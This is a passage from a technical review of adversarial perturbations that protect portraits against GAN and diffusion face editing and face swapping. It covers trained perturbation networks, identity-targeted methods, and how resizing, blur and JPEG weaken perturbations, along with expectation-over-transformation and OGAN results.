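Nearly every AGGAN output counts as disrupted under the pixel threshold, but the liveness detector accepts almost as many of them as before. AGGAN uses attention masks, as GANimation does, so its outputs may keep enough of the original photo to pass as real faces.

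The pattern also worked on two other sets of portraits, where it disrupted at least 94% of the outputs from each generator. This is good evidence that the pattern transfers to new faces, but little evidence that it transfers to new generators, because all four were used to compute it.

*LEAT* also combines several generators, but it normalises their gradients before adding them, so that a generator with large gradients doesn't dominate the sum. Its developers describe it as the first method to target GANs and diffusion models together.

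### Surrogates and trained networks

An owner without access to the editor's generator can train a surrogate that performs the same task. *Initiative Defense against Facial Manipulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs the surrogate with a second network that, once trained, produces a perturbation for a given photo without running PGD.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues train the two networks in alternation. Each round first improves the surrogate on clean photos and then adjusts the perturbation network to increase the damage to the surrogate's output. They say that starting with a fully trained surrogate works less well, because the first crude perturbations already fool it and the perturbation network converges to a poor solution.

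The loss is mainly the pixel distance between normal and disrupted edits. It also uses the surrogate's discriminator, favoring perturbations that make it classify the output as fake and as showing the wrong attribute. Yeh and colleagues' negative result therefore doesn't rule out using a discriminator together with a distance.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested the perturbations on generators with other parameters and, in most cases, other architectures. With a budget of 0.05, the trained network disrupted between 90% and 100% of the outputs, although they claim more than 93% in every case in the paper's text. Perturbations from the method of Ruiz and colleagues disrupted between 0% and 54%. Without alternating training, the network still disrupted 45% to 96%, more than the older method in every setting.

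So much of the advantage seems to come from training on many photographs. PGD on a single photo can exploit peculiarities of one generator's parameters, while a network trained on 100,000 photos may learn patterns that disrupt generators more generally. This is a conjecture, and the test used only fairly small generators that the researchers had trained themselves.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also perturbed video that an editor might use to train a new model of a person's face, as the face reenactment method Face2Face does. They altered video of a speech by Angela Merkel with a budget of 0.02, and models trained on it produced distorted faces. The reported success rates of 94% to 100% are hard to interpret because the researchers also counted outputs that would have been poor without any perturbation.

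### Optimising each photo or training a network

TAFIM also uses a trained network. The network receives the photo and a global pattern that is the same for every photo, and training optimises the network and the pattern together. The loss adds the distance between the generator's output and the chosen colour to a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Aneja and colleagues found that the network did better with the global pattern than with the photo alone. They also simulate JPEG compression during training.

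To cover several generators, they first train a separate network for each. Another network then sets each perturbation's weight at every pixel, and a last one refines the weighted sum. Training a single network on all the generators from the start gave weaker results. *ID-Guard* (2024) uses a similar starting point for its perturbation network, a pattern made by running PGD against a surrogate on a batch of faces and averaging the results.

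On the same graphics processor, 100 steps of I-FGSM took about 17.5 seconds per photo, while the TAFIM network took 10.7 milliseconds, making it roughly 1,600 times faster. Without a graphics processor, the network took 78 milliseconds on a workstation. A camera app could run such a network on every picture, whereas PGD is practical only for photos that the owner can process in advance.

However, the network has to be trained beforehand. Aneja and colleagues trained each network for 100,000 steps, and each new generator requires a new network. PGD can target a new generator as soon as its parameters are available. Aneja and colleagues consider the list of relevant generators short, because most people who edit images use a few popular programs. They counted in 2022 that about 94% of published face manipulation tools had few users. The list needs regular updating.

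They also report that, for a perturbation of a given size, their network brought the output closer to the chosen colour than I-FGSM or PGD did. Part of this advantage may come from the loss functions, because the network's loss penalises large perturbations and the one they used for I-FGSM and PGD does not. I-FGSM and PGD also take equally large steps for nearly every pixel value, including those that have little effect on the output.

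### Targeting identity in face swapping

A face swap fails if it shows the wrong person, even if it looks flawless. The owner can therefore target the program's face-recognition network, F, instead of the whole generator. Lowering the cosine similarity between F(x + δ) and F(x) makes the program insert a different identity. The calculation needs only F, and face-recognition networks are freely available.

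*NullSwap* (2025) uses this approach to protect source photos, on the grounds that the person whose face appears in the forgery is the real victim. It is trained with face-recognition networks but no face-swapping generator, so protection depends on whether the perturbation also misleads the recognition network in the editor's program, which may differ from those used in training. TAFIM instead protects the target photo, into which the editor inserts another face.

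*ID-Eraser* (2026) alters the identity vector directly, then uses a generator to build a natural-looking photo from the altered features. It needs neither a surrogate nor the gradients of the editor's program. Because it rebuilds the photo rather than just adding a small δ, a budget in grey levels describes the change poorly. *SRAP* (2026) adds a perturbation, concentrated in the parts of the face that most influence the identity vector.

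*FaceSwapGuard* (2025) seems too general in arguing that methods which disrupt the picture at pixel level hardly change its identity features and so don't prevent identity theft. In *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) adapted the method of Ruiz and colleagues to SimSwap and tested it on CelebA. The average identity similarity was 0.265, and 91.5% of the swaps fell below 0.4, their threshold for successful protection. In this white-box test, the gradient passed through SimSwap's own recognition network, so even a pixel-based loss could alter the identity. A stronger reason to target identity directly is that an owner who lacks the generator cannot compute that gradient.

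### Injecting the perturbation during diffusion

Li, Xue and colleagues propose a method called AEGIS that has no fixed budget. They argue that the maximum norm limits changes where the generator is most sensitive and allows unnecessary changes elsewhere. AEGIS uses a diffusion model to construct the protected photo, even when the editor's generator is a GAN. It adds noise to the original and then removes it in ten steps. After each step, it changes the partly restored picture in the direction that most increases the damage to the edit:

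x* = x′ + α · ∇‖G(x) − G(x′)‖²

Here x′ is the picture after the latest denoising step. The remaining steps smooth the change and fit it to the face. AEGIS repeats this process several times and also uses a second gradient that keeps the photo close to the original. When the two gradients conflict, it removes the part of each that works against the other.

The comparison with the adapted method of Ruiz and colleagues gives the argument mixed support. The results are for CelebA in the white-box setting, and PSNR here measures how closely the protected photo matches the original.

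| Generator | AEGIS: success | AEGIS: PSNR | Adapted Ruiz method: success | Adapted Ruiz method: PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 100% | 32.0 | 100% | 34.2 |
| AttGAN | 77.4% | 31.1 | 89.2% | 34.0 |
| HiSD | 94.5% | 34.4 | 70.0% | 33.7 |
| SimSwap | 100% | 34.1 | 91.5% | 35.0 |

AEGIS protects more pictures and changes them less for HiSD, but does worse on both measures for AttGAN. For StarGAN, it changes the photo more without protecting more pictures. For SimSwap, it protects more pictures, with lower PSNR but higher structural similarity to the original. Removing the fixed limit therefore helps with some generators but not all.

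AEGIS can also work without the generator's parameters. It makes small random changes to the photo, submits the altered versions to the editor's program and estimates the gradient from the outputs. With n random directions uᵢ and a small step σ, the estimate is

∇L ≈ 1/(nσ) · Σᵢ [L(x′ + σuᵢ) − L(x′ − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

In these tests, AEGIS protected 72% of photos against SimSwap and all of them against Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates new pictures of a given person. Li, Xue and colleagues state that all earlier methods were designed only for GANs, but *LEAT* is an exception. They also tested the perturbation network of Huang, Zhang and colleagues on published generators, and its success rate fell as low as 18.4% when the generator changed.

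Each gradient estimate requires 2n runs of the editor's program, and AEGIS needs a new estimate at every denoising step. Li, Xue and colleagues therefore recommend it for photos that owners prepare in advance. The owner must also know which program the editor will use and have access to it. If the program is an online service, the owner has to upload the unprotected photo to obtain G(x), and then many slightly altered copies.

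## What resizing, blurring and compression do to a perturbation

Routine resizing, blurring and compression weaken perturbations because much of a typical perturbation consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which these operations average or round away.

Resizing and blurring are linear, so a matrix T can represent each of them. The generator receives Tδ instead of δ, so the edit changes by approximately JTδ instead of Jδ. The photo owner chose δ so that the generator would amplify it, but the generator can only amplify what remains of δ after the transformation.

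How much of a pattern survives T depends mainly on the pattern's spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. Stripes one pixel wide complete a cycle every two pixels, so their frequency is 0.5, the highest a digital image can hold. Shading that takes 20 pixels to go from light to dark and back has a frequency of 0.05.

### Resizing

One common way to shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height is to replace each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average. With a budget of 6.4 grey levels (0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1), the result depends on the pattern:

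- If the perturbation alternates between +6.4 and −6.4 from one pixel to the next, each block contains eight of each. They cancel, and the pattern disappears.
- If each pixel has an independent random sign, the average of 16 values has a standard deviation of 6.4/√16, or 1.6 grey levels. A quarter of the original strength remains.
- If the perturbation is constant across the block, the average is still 6.4.

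Other resizing methods give different results. Some software keeps only one of the 16 pixels in each block. Random signs then keep their full strength, while the alternating pattern becomes a uniform shift in brightness, because every fourth pixel has the same sign. Bilinear interpolation without prior smoothing averages only the four pixels in the middle of each block, which halves the strength of random signs instead of quartering it. An owner who knows that the editor will shrink the photo by a factor of four therefore can't predict exactly what the generator will receive without also knowing the resizing method.

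Resizing also changes the scale of whatever part of the perturbation survives. A wave 32 pixels long in the original is 8 pixels long after the image is shrunk by a factor of four. The generator may respond strongly to one wavelength and weakly to the other, so a pattern can keep its full strength and still stop disrupting the edit.

### Preprocessing before the generator

Face editors usually find the face, crop the picture around it, rotate it so that the eyes are level and resize it to the generator's input size. If a face spans 1,024 pixels in a phone photo and the generator takes a 256-by-256 image, the software shrinks the face by a factor of four. These steps can make a perturbation fail even though none of them is meant to remove it.

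Rotation and alignment also weaken a perturbation, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and the software has to interpolate. If it shifts the picture half a pixel sideways using linear interpolation, each new value is the average of two neighbours. This removes one-pixel stripes, even though the picture stays the same size. A pattern with a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel keeps 71% of its strength, and one with a frequency of 0.05 keeps 99%.

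An owner can prepare for shrinking by computing the perturbation at the generator's input size and repeating each value over a 4 by 4 pixel block in the full-size photo. Averaging then restores the perturbation exactly if the blocks line up. If the editor's crop starts two pixels further right, each new pixel mixes two neighbouring blocks equally, and blocks with opposite signs cancel.

Tests on small pictures can miss this problem. Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) compared seven protection methods on eight generators, but they resized all portraits to 256 by 256 pixels first, so their results do not show what happens to a perturbation when a full-size photo is shrunk. They did test JPEG compression, blur and noise, all of which weakened plain PGD.

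### Blur

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ, measured in pixels. It multiplies the strength of a pattern with frequency f by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The table shows what fraction of a striped pattern's strength remains, with four-pixel averaging for comparison. The averaging figures are upper limits, because the result also depends on where the stripes fall relative to the blocks.

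| Frequency (cycles per pixel) | Pixels per cycle | Averaging over 4 pixels | Blur, σ = 1.5 | Blur, σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 6% | <0.1% |
| 0.125 | 8 | 65% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 94% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 99% | 98% | 93% |

The owner cannot compensate for the loss at high frequencies by making the pattern stronger. At a frequency of 0.25 and σ = 1.5, the pattern would have to be 16 times as strong, raising it from 6.4 grey levels to more than 100. At a frequency of 0.05, it would only have to be 12% stronger.

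Blur also lowers the quality of the image somewhat, since it removes eyelashes and single hairs along with the perturbation. But it keeps the shape of the face and its broad shading, which matter more for many edits. The loss is more visible in smaller pictures, so a blur of σ = 1.5 that is hard to notice on a face 1,024 pixels wide is obvious on one 128 pixels wide.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, measured how blurring affects protection against SimSwap, using 1,000 pairs of portraits and a perturbation budget of 0.05. They computed perturbations to withstand added noise, then blurred the photos. Identity similarity rose to 0.52–0.53, about the same as the 0.52 for unprotected photos, so no protection remained. This fits the frequency explanation, although which frequencies the perturbations used cannot be determined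 from similarity scores alone.

### JPEG compression

JPEG reduces a photo's file size in five steps:

1. The encoder converts red, green and blue into a brightness channel (Y) and two colour channels (Cb and Cr). A perturbation that changes red, green and blue equally affects only Y.
2. It usually halves the width and height of the colour channels, often by averaging 2 by 2 pixels. This is called chroma subsampling. Colour patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel disappear, and random ones lose half their strength.
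3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, which range from uniform to very fine. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) computes the weights, called coefficients.
4. It divides each coefficient by a number from a table, the step, and rounds the result to the nearest whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers into a compact file without losing anything further.

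To display the picture, a decoder multiplies each whole number by its step size and reverses the other operations. Nearly all the loss comes from chroma subsampling and the rounding in step 4.

The steps are larger for fine patterns. *Countering Adversarial Examples* (2021) explains that the table sacrifices high frequencies to preserve low ones because people are less sensitive to information lost at high frequencies. CCITT (1992), the standards body that published JPEG, derived its two example tables from experiments on human vision. The tables are optional, but the popular video program FFmpeg, for instance, uses them in its *jpegquanttables.c* file.

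The coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, each from 0 to 7, is

F(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here f(x,y) is the pixel value, C(0) = 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other frequencies. The transform is linear, so the coefficients of the photo and the perturbation add up, as *Feature Distillation* (2018) points out. The perturbation's effect on each coefficient can therefore be calculated separately.

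### What a budget of 6.4 grey levels can do

At quality 50, common JPEG software uses the example tables unchanged. The brightness step for the finest pattern (u = v = 7) is 99. The owner changes this coefficient most by raising every pixel where the product of the cosines is positive and lowering every pixel where it is negative. The absolute values of the cosines add up to 5.126 in each direction, so the largest possible change is

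6.4 · ¼ · 5.126² ≈ 42

A coefficient of zero has to change by half a quantization step, 49.5, before it rounds to another value. On smooth skin, where the photo's coefficient is close to zero, the encoder therefore removes the pattern completely, even if the owner uses the whole perturbation budget on it.

The slowest horizontal pattern (u = 1, v = 0) has a step of only 11. Its coefficient can change by

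6.4 · ¼ · (1/√2) · 5.126 · 8 ≈ 46

If the coefficient was zero before, 46 divided by 11 rounds to 4, and the decoder restores 44. Nearly the whole change survives.

By the same calculation, a budget of 6.4 cannot change a zero coefficient for 18 of the 64 brightness patterns. The colour table is stricter, with a step of 99 for 51 of its 64 patterns, and the budget cannot change a zero coefficient for 48 of those 51. After subsampling, a colour block also covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photo, so only coarse colour patterns survive.

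A perturbation spread over many patterns does worse than these limits suggest. The DCT preserves the sum of the squared values in a block, so random changes of ±6.4 in brightness give each of the 64 coefficients a typical size of 6.4. That exceeds half a step for only four patterns. Much more of the perturbation survives compression if the owner concentrates the budget on a few slow patterns.

Higher quality settings use smaller steps. The table shows how many grey levels the owner must change the image by to make a zero coefficient nonzero when the entire change follows that one pattern.

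| JPEG quality | Step, slow pattern | Grey levels needed | Step, finest pattern | Grey levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 | 0.8 | 99 | 7.5 |
| 75 | 6 | 0.4 | 50 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 1.5 |

For the slow pattern, a change of one grey level is enough at all three settings.

In hair and other textured areas, the photo's coefficients are often far from zero, so rounding is less predictable. Suppose the finest pattern has a coefficient of 30 in the photo and the perturbation adds 25. The photo's coefficient alone rounds to 0, but the sum of 55 rounds to one full step, which the decoder restores as 99. Compression has turned a change of 25 into a change of 99. Some of the perturbation can therefore survive at high frequencies, but in a distorted form that the owner did not plan for unless the calculation included JPEG.

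### Measurements of JPEG's effect

Measurements agree with these calculations on the direction of the effect, but its size is less certain. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56.5% of the energy in the high-frequency coefficients survives at quality 50, compared with at least 95% at the lowest frequencies. The paper used only four portraits and aimed to protect against a diffusion model, not a GAN. It also states that JPEG eliminates 60–80% of the protective signal of earlier methods, which is hard to reconcile with 56.5% surviving in the worst-affected band.

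Fardin and colleagues argue that ordinary perturbations concentrate in high frequencies because the rounding step in compression has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the optimisation gets no information about compression. This explains why PGD doesn't avoid high frequencies, but the concentration there must also depend on the network and on the use of gradient signs.

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) found that the success rate of attacks on classifiers fell most steeply between no compression and JPEG at quality 100, which loses hardly anything in the frequency domain. Some of these attacks, such as DeepFool, make the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, so losing a little of that change is enough to restore the correct answer. A generator has no decision boundary, so the damage to an edit should shrink more gradually as the perturbation weakens. The classifier result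 therefore probably overstates how easily light compression defeats a strong perturbation on a GAN.

### Cropping, flipping, noise and colour changes

Mirroring a photo can defeat a perturbation even though it keeps every pixel value and every frequency. In Yao and colleagues' tests on SimSwap, identity similarity after a horizontal flip averaged 0.46 over perturbations computed for various transformations, not much below the 0.52 for unprotected photos. Cropping gave 0.47. The perturbation's values are chosen for particular places on the face, and a flip moves them to the wrong places.

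In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) had similarly inferred from tests on classifiers that perturbations are sensitive to position and scale. They took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each perturbed 224 by 224 image, enlarged them and averaged the classifier's predictions. The classifier was then correct on 40% to 60% of the images, compared with 76% on clean ones. Before cropping, the attacks had succeeded on nearly every image. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the result partly reflects the classifier's training on randomly cropped images. Averaging edits of 30 different crops also wouldn't give an editor one sharp portrait.

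They also tried storing each pixel value with only 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values about 36 grey levels apart. A change of 6.4 grey levels alters the stored value only if the original was close to the border between two of these values. If pixel values are spread evenly, this happens to about 18% of pixels.

Added noise masks a perturbation without removing it. Baek and colleagues found that noise weakens perturbations made with plain PGD. If the generator were exactly linear, the edit would contain the effects of both the perturbation and the noise, and the disruption would hardly change because random noise has little effect. The weakening may occur because PGD fits the perturbation closely to one exact input, and noise moves the photo to a nearby point where the generator responds differently.

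Colour adjustments vary in their effect:

- Raising the brightness by a constant leaves the perturbation intact except where pixel values reach the end of their range.
- Reducing the contrast by 20% reduces the perturbation by 20%.
- A gamma correction with exponent 2 halves the perturbation at a dark value of 64 and enlarges it by half at a light value of 192.
- Converting the photo to grey removes any part of the perturbation that changes only colour.
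- Shifting the hue moves the pattern from one colour channel to another, where the generator may not respond to it.

### Why surviving perturbations are easier to see

To survive resizing, blur and JPEG together, a perturbation should vary slowly across the picture and be concentrated in a few coarse patterns, mostly in brightness. It also has to work when the face is slightly shifted, rotated or rescaled. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) observes that slowly varying, or low-frequency, perturbations remain after ordinary compression, and that quantisation strong enough to remove them also degrades the image.

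The drawback for the owner is visibility, which can be roughly estimated from the JPEG tables. According to CCITT, a picture compressed with half the example steps is usually "nearly indistinguishable" from the original. With half the steps, rounding changes a coefficient by at most a quarter of the value in the table, or 2.75 for the slow pattern and about 25 for the finest one. A perturbation of 6.4 grey levels can change these coefficients by 46 and 42 respectively. That is about 17 times the nearly invisible level for the slow pattern but only 1.7 times for the finest, although both perturbations have the same maximum norm.

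The owner can reduce the budget, since the slow pattern survives compression at quality 50 even at a strength of one grey level. But the perturbation must still be strong enough to ruin the edit, and the generator may not be very sensitive to slow patterns. Smooth noise hardly changed the output of the CycleGAN that Chu and colleagues studied. Perturbations that survive blur do affect SimSwap. When Yao and colleagues included blur in calculating the perturbation, the identity similarity after blurring fell to between 0.24 and 0.28.

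JPEG quantizes every block of a channel with the same step sizes, so an owner can make a low-frequency perturbation stronger in hair and other textured areas, where changes are harder to notice, than on skin. This makes it easier for the perturbation to survive compression without being noticed, but portraits with large smooth areas have few places to hide it.

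## Computing perturbations over many transformations at once

A photo owner can include operations such as blur, resizing or a shifted crop in the calculation, so that PGD searches for a perturbation that still damages the edit afterwards. If the owner knows exactly what the editor's software does to the photo, they only have to add that operation before the generator. Usually they know only a range of possibilities, so they have to optimise for many of them together.

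### Expectation over transformation

The standard method comes from research on image classifiers. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted pictures and objects that a classifier would mislabel from many angles and in different lighting. They called their method expectation over transformation (EOT). For a photo editor, EOT replaces the loss for one exact input with an average:

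maximise E[‖G(t(x + δ)) − G(t(x))‖²], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here t is a transformation, such as a blur of a certain strength, and E is the average over transformations drawn from a distribution that the owner chooses. G(t(x)) is the result of applying the same transformation to the unprotected photo and then editing it.

The owner can't compute this average exactly, because there are far too many possible crops, rotations and blur strengths. But the distribution does not depend on δ, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. A random sample of n transformations therefore gives an unbiased estimate:

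∇E[L(t)] = E[∇L(t)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇L(tᵢ)

The loop differs from ordinary PGD only in its inner part:

```
δ ← random values between −ε and ε
repeat N times:
    g ← 0
    repeat n times:
        t ← transformation drawn from the distribution
        loss ← distance between G(t(x + δ)) and G(t(x))
        g ← g + (gradient of loss with respect to δ) / n
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
    δ ← clip δ to the range from −ε to ε
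    δ ← clip(x + δ) − x        # keep pixel values valid
return x + δ
```

The inner loop makes each step take about n times as long. At the speed that Aneja and colleagues measured for I-FGSM, 100 steps with ten transformations each would take about three minutes per photo. Increasing n reduces the random error of the average slowly, by a factor of the square root of n. Since the loop draws new transformations at every step, a run with n = 1 still covers many of them.

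The choice of comparison picture matters when a transformation moves the face. If the editor mirrors a portrait before giving it blond hair, the edit comes out mirrored too. Its pixel distance from the unmirrored edit is large even without a perturbation, so the owner's loss would count the mirroring as damage even though the edit looks undamaged. Comparing with G(t(x)) avoids this. The choice matters less for face swapping when the owner's photo supplies the identity, because the output keeps the pose of the other picture.

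### How averaging changes the perturbation

If T is the matrix for a blur or a resizing, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to δ as Tᵀg, where g is the gradient at the generator's input. For Gaussian blur, Tᵀ is the same blur except near the edges of the image, so PGD follows a blurred gradient. The blur removes nearly all of the fine detail from the gradient, leaving it little influence on the gradient's signs. The perturbation therefore becomes coarse even if the owner doesn't explicitly require it.

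If T shrinks the photo by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, Tᵀ copies each gradient value to all 16 pixels of its block. PGD therefore produces blocks of equal values, which work only if the editor's crop lines up with them. Combining the shrinking with random crop positions steers PGD towards patterns that work for many alignments.

Added noise moves the photo to a slightly different point each time, so PGD looks for a perturbation that works throughout a neighbourhood of the photo. The noise does not change the gradient's frequencies, so the perturbation can still contain fine patterns that blur would remove.

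### Early tests on classifiers and segmentation networks

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 images. For each image, they sampled random transformations that included rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. They then tested each finished image under 1,000 new random transformations, and the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of cases on average.

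They also 3D-printed a toy turtle with a perturbed surface and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs. It labelled a similarly perturbed baseball an espresso in 59. The researchers had only approximated the lighting, camera noise and printing errors, so a rough model of the transformations can be good enough.

EOT gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen distribution. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution generally needs a larger perturbation. For example, resisting rotation alone takes a smaller perturbation than resisting rotation, shifting and rescaling together. If the perturbation's size is limited, protecting a photo against another transformation therefore weakens its protection elsewhere, unless the same pattern works for both.

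Attacks on classifiers are an imperfect guide to attacks on photo editors, because they only have to change one label. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) studies networks that output a whole map, with a label such as "person" or "car" for every pixel. One of them, Deeplab v2, can process a picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size with the same parameters. The table shows how much of its normal accuracy remained after a perturbation of at most 8 grey levels, so lower figures mean more damage.

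| Perturbation computed at | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of full size | 18.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 75% of full size | 92.0% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
| 100% of full size | 96.9% | 89.9% | 15.5% |
| All three sizes together | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.8% |

A perturbation computed at one size did almost nothing at most of the others. One computed for all three sizes together did at most 2.5 percentage points less damage at each size than one computed for that size alone. This is encouraging for owners who worry about resizing, but the perturbation was tested only at the three sizes used to compute it. Deeplab v2 also combines its three predictions by taking the most confident one at each pixel, whereas EOT uses an average.

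Arnab and colleagues then tried random transformations. JPEG compression at qualities from 50 to 100 and Gaussian blur with σ up to 2 had both made ordinary perturbations much less effective. When they averaged gradients over ten random draws, compression and blur protected the network only marginally, and converting the picture to grey or jittering its colours did not protect it at all.

They also computed perturbations for one transformation and tested them on another. Those made for JPEG or blur transferred poorly to grey conversion and colour jitter, and those made for grey conversion transferred best. They did not determine why perturbations made for some transformations transfer better than those made for others.

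### Spread-spectrum: one blur per step

Ruiz and colleagues applied the idea to image translation. They were most concerned with blur, which Athalye and colleagues had not included in their distributions. They first tested the case where the owner knows exactly which blur the editor will use. On StarGAN, ten steps of PGD without any blur disrupted every output, with a mean L² difference of 0.981. When the editor used Gaussian blur with σ = 1.5 and the calculation included that same blur, 89.2% of the outputs were still disrupted, but the mean difference fell to 0.133.

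Most of the disruptions therefore still meet the threshold when the calculation includes the right blur, but most of the distortion is lost. An image owner who has to guess the blur is unlikely to do better.

For the case where the owner doesn't know the blur, Ruiz and colleagues propose a "spread-spectrum" method that cycles through K blurs of different types and strengths, using one at each step. Their version of EOT computes the loss for all K blurs at every step. Spread-spectrum needs one forward and backward pass per step instead of K, so it is roughly K times faster.

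The update formula printed in the paper applies the blur to the generator's output, as fₖ(G(x)), where fₖ is the k-th blur. The text describes blurring the photo before editing, which would be G(fₖ(x)). Only the second version makes the perturbation resist preprocessing. The first favors perturbations that cause coarse damage in the edited picture, whether or not they survive preprocessing. The formula also uses the whole budget ε as the step size, while the paper's ordinary method uses a smaller value. Both look like notation errors, and a reimplementation should apply the blur before the generator.

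Both methods withstood several types and strengths of blur, with similar results overall. Spread-spectrum did better against strong Gaussian blur, while EOT did better on average against box blur, which replaces each pixel with the unweighted average of the pixels in a square around it.

The way the two methods combine gradients could explain part of the difference. EOT adds the gradients before taking the sign, so blurs with large gradients outweigh strong blurs, which have small gradients. Spread-spectrum takes the sign for each blur separately, so every blur has the same influence. Ruiz and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the results with box blur.

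Spread-spectrum loses its speed advantage over EOT if the owner runs EOT with one random blur per step. The two methods then differ only in whether the order of the blurs is random or fixed. In the GANimation experiments, too, cycling through the expressions disrupted more outputs than summing over all of them. Summing at every step may be a poor use of computing time.

### When the editor trains on the protected photos

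StarGAN and SimSwap edit a photo with parameters fixed in advance. Other face-swapping programs need to train a new model on hundreds or thousands of pictures of the person. If the owner has protected these pictures, the perturbation becomes part of the training data.

If the generator is already trained, its parameters θ are fixed, and the owner chooses the perturbation δ to maximise the damage. If the generator is trained on the protected photos, θ depends on δ, and training may adapt the model until the perturbation has no effect. A perturbation that survives JPEG compression can fail against such training, and one that disrupts training may do little to a generator that is already trained.

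Yang, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against GAN-based Deepfake Attacks via Transformation-aware Adversarial Faces*, studied an open-source face-swapping GAN. Its training software randomly resizes, crops and warps every picture, so a perturbation must survive these operations to influence the model. The researchers included random resizing, rotation, shifting and warping in PGD, all of which have usable gradients, and sampled new transformations at each step.

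The discriminator matters here because the editor trains the model. Yang and colleagues computed perturbations that raised the loss of an already trained discriminator on genuine faces, then trained new models on the perturbed faces. They argue that the new discriminator easily recognises these faces, so the generator can no longer learn by fooling it. Consistent with this, the new discriminators had lower losses than normal and the generators had higher ones.

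They measured the damage by using a Fourier transform to estimate how much fine noise the swapped faces contained. The experiment covered 16 pairs of people at two picture sizes. Fine noise rose by an average of 59% with a budget of 0.1 and 16% with a budget of 0.05. Random noise with a budget of 0.1 raised it by 24%. A budget of 0.1 is 25.5 or 12.75 grey levels, depending on the pixel scale.

The evidence is much weaker when the owner doesn't know the editor's model. The researchers trained a smaller network on perturbations computed with the larger one, using other people as the second face. Across their eight published comparisons, these perturbations raised fine noise by about 3% on average, compared with about 2% for purely random perturbations. None of the models in the main comparison used a perturbation computed without transformations, so it is unclear how much the transformations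 contributed.

In their main tests, Yang and colleagues protected all the training pictures of the target person. Mixing in unprotected pictures generally reduced the effect on the generator's loss, so people with years of unprotected photos online may see a weaker effect than the main tests showed.

Segalis and Galili (2020) tested a case closer to this one in *OGAN*. They protected 444 frames from one video of a person, but the editor also had several thousand unprotected pictures of the same face. The face-swapping programs they attacked are autoencoders, not GANs, despite the method's name. Each has one encoder shared by both people and a separate decoder for each.

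OGAN trains a perturbation network and a face-swapping model in alternation. The face-swapping model learns to reconstruct faces from data that include the protected frames. The perturbation network learns to make the model's output look rotated and shifted by a different random amount in each frame. The swapped face then jumps about in the video, even though no pixel value of the original changed by more than two grey levels. Because the two are trained together, the perturbation network can find changes that the face-swapping model doesn't learn to ignore.

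Segalis and Galili compared OGAN with the distorting attack of Yeh and colleagues, which runs PGD on a finished model. They measured how much each attack increased the differences between neighbouring frames of the swapped video, relative to a swap of the unprotected video. A score of 0.061 means a 6.1% increase.

| Perturbation | Editor trains on the protected frames | Editor trains without them |
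|---|---|---|
| Distorting attack | 0.019 | 0.270 |
| OGAN | 0.061 | 0.184 |

Training on the protected frames removed 93% of the distorting attack's effect and 67% of OGAN's. Extending training from 200,000 to 500,000 iterations reduced OGAN's score only to 0.054, so its effect persisted. OGAN is the better choice if the editor is likely to train on the protected video, but the distorting attack is better otherwise.

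The advantage was less clear with other face-swapping models. On one of them, realface, OGAN scored 0.149 and the distorting attack 0.159 when training included the protected frames. All the scores come from a single protected video, and the experiments did not test blur or compression separately. The OGAN results show that a perturbation can keep some effect through training, but they give little evidence about whether it would also survive a social network's processing.

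### Thirty transformations tested against each other

EOT requires the owner to choose a distribution, and the usual choice is to give every transformation on a list the same probability. Yao and colleagues tested whether that is sensible in their SimSwap experiments, which used portraits from the FFHQ collection. They tried 30 transformations in six categories, most of them at nine strengths:

| Category | Transformations |
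|---|---|
| Noise | normal, uniform, speckle, Poisson, salt, pepper |
| Colour space | changes in HSV, Lab, XYZ and YUV; mixing with grey |
| Blur | box, median, motion, Gaussian |
| Stylisation | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, gamma, solarising, sharpening |
| Compression | JPEG, removal of Fourier frequencies, reduced precision |
| Geometry | affine changes, cropping, horizontal flip, vertical flip, swirl |

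For each transformation, they ran 100 steps of EOT using only that one and then tested the perturbation against all 30.

Perturbations computed with normal, speckle or uniform noise kept identity similarity between 0.25 and 0.32 when the editor added these kinds of noise, compared with 0.52 for unprotected photos. They failed against blur, as expected from the gradient calculation.

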